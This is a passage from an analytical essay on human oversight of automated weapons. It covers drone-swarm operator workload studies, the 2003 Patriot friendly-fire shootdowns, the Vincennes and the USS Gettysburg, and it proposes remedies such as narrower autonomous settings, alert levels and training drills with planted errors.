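| November 11, a shift with simulated vehicles only | 72 of 761 | 9.5% |
| November 16, while visitors watched | 70 of 432 | 16.2% |
| November 16, after the visitors left | 57 of 1,216 | 4.7% |
| November 17, high winds and network failures | 76 of 1,250 | 6.1% |

Some overloads were long despite the low average. On November 16 the team wanted to impress its visitors, so the commander launched vehicles as fast as possible and stepped in early when they blocked each other's paths. The longest overload that day came after the visitors had left and lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still active, which ones the exercise had put out of action and which needed new batteries. That is more than five times as long as the 40-second drone attacks described above.

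The two commanders had helped to build the system and used it for several hours a week, so ordinary soldiers might do worse. Their virtual-reality headsets left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from a model in place of measured visual workload. This is a serious gap because one commander rated vision as the largest part of the work. Other people changed the batteries and watched for safety. Some of the vehicles were simulated, although more than 80 were real on the main days of data collection.

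The commanders were not checking each vehicle's decisions. In an Oregon State University article, Adams compared them to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments. Software could choose the vehicles for a task, and each vehicle planned its own route. Approving one decision for each of 100 drones, at six seconds per decision, would take a commander ten minutes. The exercise is good evidence that one trained person can assign tasks to about 100 robots, but it provides little evidence about whether that person could stop one of them from attacking the wrong target.

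Operators may be affected by sudden changes in the number of drones as well as by the total. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour. When a clip had eight more drones than the one before, participants were less accurate than when the number had stayed the same. Changes of two or four drones had no clear effect on accuracy, but after a small decrease people tended to report a higher workload than they normally would for that number of drones.

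These were small online studies of a task that software could do. Still, they suggest that a counter-drone crew may do worst just after a wave appears on its screen, when the crew has the least time to recover. Hunt and colleagues also consider it impractical to set a single limit on how many drones a person can manage, because the limit depends on the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour.

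Newer trials with soldiers have produced few public figures. Zoldi's *Mission-Centric Autonomy* describes Project Peace Garden, in which University of North Dakota researchers track the eye movements and mental workload of operators managing real drones. The aim is for one infantry soldier to command dozens of machines from a simple tablet or headset, but the article doesn't report how many anyone has managed.

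### How the Patriot came to fire by itself

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has an approval mode, which the Army calls semi-automatic, and a veto mode, which it calls automatic. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how the Army came to rely on the automatic mode. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had by then worked with Patriot on and off for more than 35 years.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when almost any risk would have been acceptable. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, where mistakes are more likely. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

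When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised operators not to use automatic mode. That guidance changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud missiles left operators too little time to manage each step. GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a Pentagon account, reports that Patriots began reacting to false targets on January 18, two days before the first real missile attack in that theatre. Soldiers had no part in the decision to fire. Units later switched to a manual mode that let operators make that decision.

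The Army didn't retain that lesson. Hawley writes that its apparent success against the Scuds made it complacent, and that it then used less experienced crews and trained them less. By 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

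Over 30 days in Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews faced nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 allied flights, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. The Patriots engaged all nine missiles, at least eight of them successfully, but also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

Some crews had reason to doubt their screens even before the invasion. The television station CBS-11 (2004) reported hundreds of false missile tracks. Robert Riggs, a reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, said in *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004) that some of the missiles on the screens didn't exist and others were American aircraft. Operators wondered which targets were real. They may have trusted the software too much, but they had few ways to check it.

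### The British Tornado

On March 22, 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing both men aboard. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and a symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The criteria for such missiles were very broad because they had to cover models from around the world, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The Tornado's friend-or-foe (IFF) transponder had probably lost power, although it appeared to the crew to be working.

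American and British investigators stressed different causes. US Central Command blamed the transponder for the misidentification and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The UK Ministry of Defence also listed the criteria for classifying missiles, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and "autonomous Patriot battery operation". "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the software needed no crew. FlightGlobal (2004) linked this separation to the state of the battery's communications equipment.

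It is less clear whether a person approved the shot. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and the speed of automated action were probably enough to cause the loss of the Tornado.

The crew that shot down the Tornado seems to have lacked information more than time. A 2004 press report in the AI Incident Database describes a split-second decision, but The Cove reports three minutes between the false classification and the aircraft's destruction. Even allowing for the missile's flight, the crew might have had time to ask a headquarters about friendly aircraft, if the link had worked and somebody there had known.

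### The order that fired a missile

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. On April 2, a false missile track appeared, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

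A Patriot operator wanted only to ready the launchers, but the software was in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The missile's seeker, searching for a ballistic missile, locked onto a US Navy F/A-18. The missile destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

According to Central Command's summary, as relayed in another press report in the AI Incident Database, the battery instead mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and the headquarters it notified made the same mistake. On either account, asking a second group of people didn't provide an independent check.

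The standby rule was a reasonable safeguard as long as people remembered which mode the software was in, but if they forgot, an order to get ready had the same effect as an order to fire.

The Defense Science Board found three main shortfalls. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". And Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, not a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board noted that operators had learned to trust the software and recommended giving them more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

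Hawley's account suggests that control alone would not have been enough. Crews rehearsed fixed procedures until they qualified for duty, but had little practice in deciding when the machine was wrong. The Army's inquiry criticised these "rote drills". A general later asked how to keep soldiers alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do this reliably. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the crew can press a button to stop it.

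Hawley had warned the Army about these dangers in 1992, so he has some stake in being proved right. But the board, which had given no such warning, also found that the crews' training and the automatic procedures were not suited to the war.

*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on how armed forces buy and develop software. It describes another Patriot failure, in which the computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but didn't treat it as urgent because they doubted crews would run the computer that long without restarting it. Better training in overruling the machine would not have helped a crew that didn't know about the fault.

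### The Vincennes and the Navy's approach

Operators can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Its Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the Stark, the year before.

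*Machine Failing* includes the Vincennes among its cases of flawed software development, so correct data in the computer may not settle who was to blame. The crew also needed to see and understand that data under pressure.

Aegis and Patriot have similar functions, but Kahn and colleagues found that the Navy and the Army used them very differently.

| | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | One mode | Three functions that the crew can switch on separately |
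| Approval mode | Semi-automatic | Auto SM |
| Veto mode | Automatic | Auto-Special |
| Usual practice | Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors help identify a target, and can do so manually even in an automatic mode |

The comparison shows that rules and training can change how much control people have over very similar technology. It can't show which approach is safer, because the two disasters happened in different wars and there are no comparable error rates.

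The Navy's approach also left little to judgement when time was short. A 1991 training manual quoted in the study warned sailors that IFF equipment could fail and advised them to have as many aircraft as possible check an unknown contact. But if there was little time and no correct reply came, they were to assume the contact was an enemy. A person following that rule makes the same decision as simple software would. The rule also works poorly where most aircraft are friendly, because a missing reply is weak evidence of hostility.

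### The Gettysburg fires on its own aircraft

On December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The Houthis had been firing drones and missiles at the carrier group that night, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the returning jet for an anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship fired at a second F/A-18 and narrowly missed. Business Insider reported that it also targeted a third friendly aircraft but didn't fire. None of the aircrew suffered serious injuries.

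The Navy published a 152-page investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a rapid series of mistakes after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. By the time commanders realised what was happening, it was too late to use "Bittersweet", the code word for possible friendly fire.

In a statement quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), the Navy blamed the shootdown on too little training with the rest of the carrier group, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, where crew members speak up when a shipmate is making a mistake. Officials insisted that the shootdown was preventable despite the pressure of constant attacks, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

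The case is evidence against the idea that the Navy's larger teams solve the problem. More people can catch more mistakes only if they have different information or are willing to contradict each other. The crew was right not to fire at the third aircraft, and what stopped them deserves as much study as the two launches.

### Drone crews and the Washington hearing

Drone crews have said little in public about accepting or refusing targets suggested by software. The Ukrainian pilot who found his unit's targeting systems unfinished was criticizing the product, not describing a refusal in combat. Ukrainian pilots generally pick the target before the guidance software takes over, so they are less exposed to automation bias than operators who see the machine's choice first.

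Some recent evidence about the time people have to check a machine's decisions comes from a hearing on targeting software, not drone swarms or counter-drone guns. Witnesses told Congress in Washington on September 16, 2026, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

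Analysts checking targets for a planned strike can have far longer than 22 seconds, but they may have far more targets to check. If software proposes 100 targets a day and a proper check takes half an hour, one analyst can check 16 in an eight-hour shift. She could approve all 100 by spending less than five minutes on each, and the records would still show that a person had approved every target.

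### Narrower settings and alert levels

One remedy is to let the machine act by itself only against objects that meet strict conditions. In the example of eight drones, veto mode might apply only to objects that come in over the sea, fly faster than any friendly drone and stay outside the corridors for returning aircraft. If five of the eight meet these conditions, the operator has just enough time to review the other three.

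This depends on choosing the right criteria. The criteria that matched the Tornado to a missile were too broad. If the criteria are narrow, an enemy who learns them can send drones that don't meet them. Those drones would go to the operator and could overload her again.

Crews can use narrow settings only if the system offers them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. The group wants weapons certified before the Pentagon awards a contract. Patriot's all-or-nothing automatic mode supports the argument about oversight, since no crew could redesign it during a war. But "largely fixed" seems too strong, because the Army and the Navy gave people very different roles with similar equipment.

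With alert levels, a base could stay in approval mode on quiet nights, when most alarms are likely to be false, and switch to veto mode only during a mass attack. The higher level should expire after a set time unless a commander renews it. Someone also has to raise the level early enough, since a 30-second call to headquarters leaves only 10 seconds to stop a drone that is 40 seconds away.

The loss of the F/A-18 shows how such a scheme can go wrong. An order to prepare a weapon must never also authorise it to fire, and every screen should show the current mode. Commanders can also overreact to a mistake. After that loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. No more ballistic missiles came, which was lucky because, as Hawley notes, they often arrive too fast for units to wait for approval.

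### More people and better drills

Adding operators helps if they divide the work. Three people who can each review three drones in 22 seconds could cover all eight. But if coordination adds two seconds to every decision, each person would have time for only two, and together they would cover six. Automatically assigning each drone to one operator would avoid most of that delay.

Operators could instead check each other's decisions, which is slower and works only if their mistakes differ. Two people looking at the same false label may well both accept it. The check would work better if the second person had a camera or a direct line to the unit that controls friendly flights.

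Drills with planted errors address the weakness that Hawley found in Patriot training. A crew might face 20 alarms, including a friendly jet with a dead transponder that returns during an attack, and a missile track with no real missile. Instructors should score the crew on both the attackers it stops and the false targets it declines to engage, because a crew scored only on speed learns to accept every label the system assigns. They should also cut the link to headquarters in some drills, to see whether the crew knows what it may do alone.

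The Army adopted some of this after 2003. Hawley reports that it added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the software's classifications. But it didn't lengthen training much, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. In later tests of new software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script. Planted errors therefore need to vary so that crews don't just learn another fixed procedure. The Gettysburg's experience suggests that ships and aircraft should also practise together, with friendly aircraft landing during a simulated attack.

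### Protecting operators who refuse

An operator may be blamed for refusing to fire if the drone turns out to be hostile, or for approving the shot if it turns out to be friendly. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the Patriot tactical director because he hadn't stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley considered this unfair, since the crew had done what the Army trained it to do and the board already knew the outcome.

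Operators can also come under pressure to fire. The Pentagon's 2026 rule that treats refusals as a "risk of inaction" applies to officials who approve equipment, not to operators, but a commander who treated refusals in combat the same way would teach crews to fire when in doubt.

The fairest protection for operators is a rule, written in advance, that investigators judge a decision by what the operator could see and find out at the time. The rule should cover mistaken approvals as well as mistaken refusals, because operators have a reason to approve if only refusals are investigated.

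Junior crew members need protection too, because 22 seconds is too short to ask permission to object. A crew could let anyone call a six-second hold on a shot. With eight drones approaching, each hold would leave time for about one fewer review, which matters during an attack. Commanders could limit holds at the highest alert level, but they should keep at least one for a target that might have people aboard.
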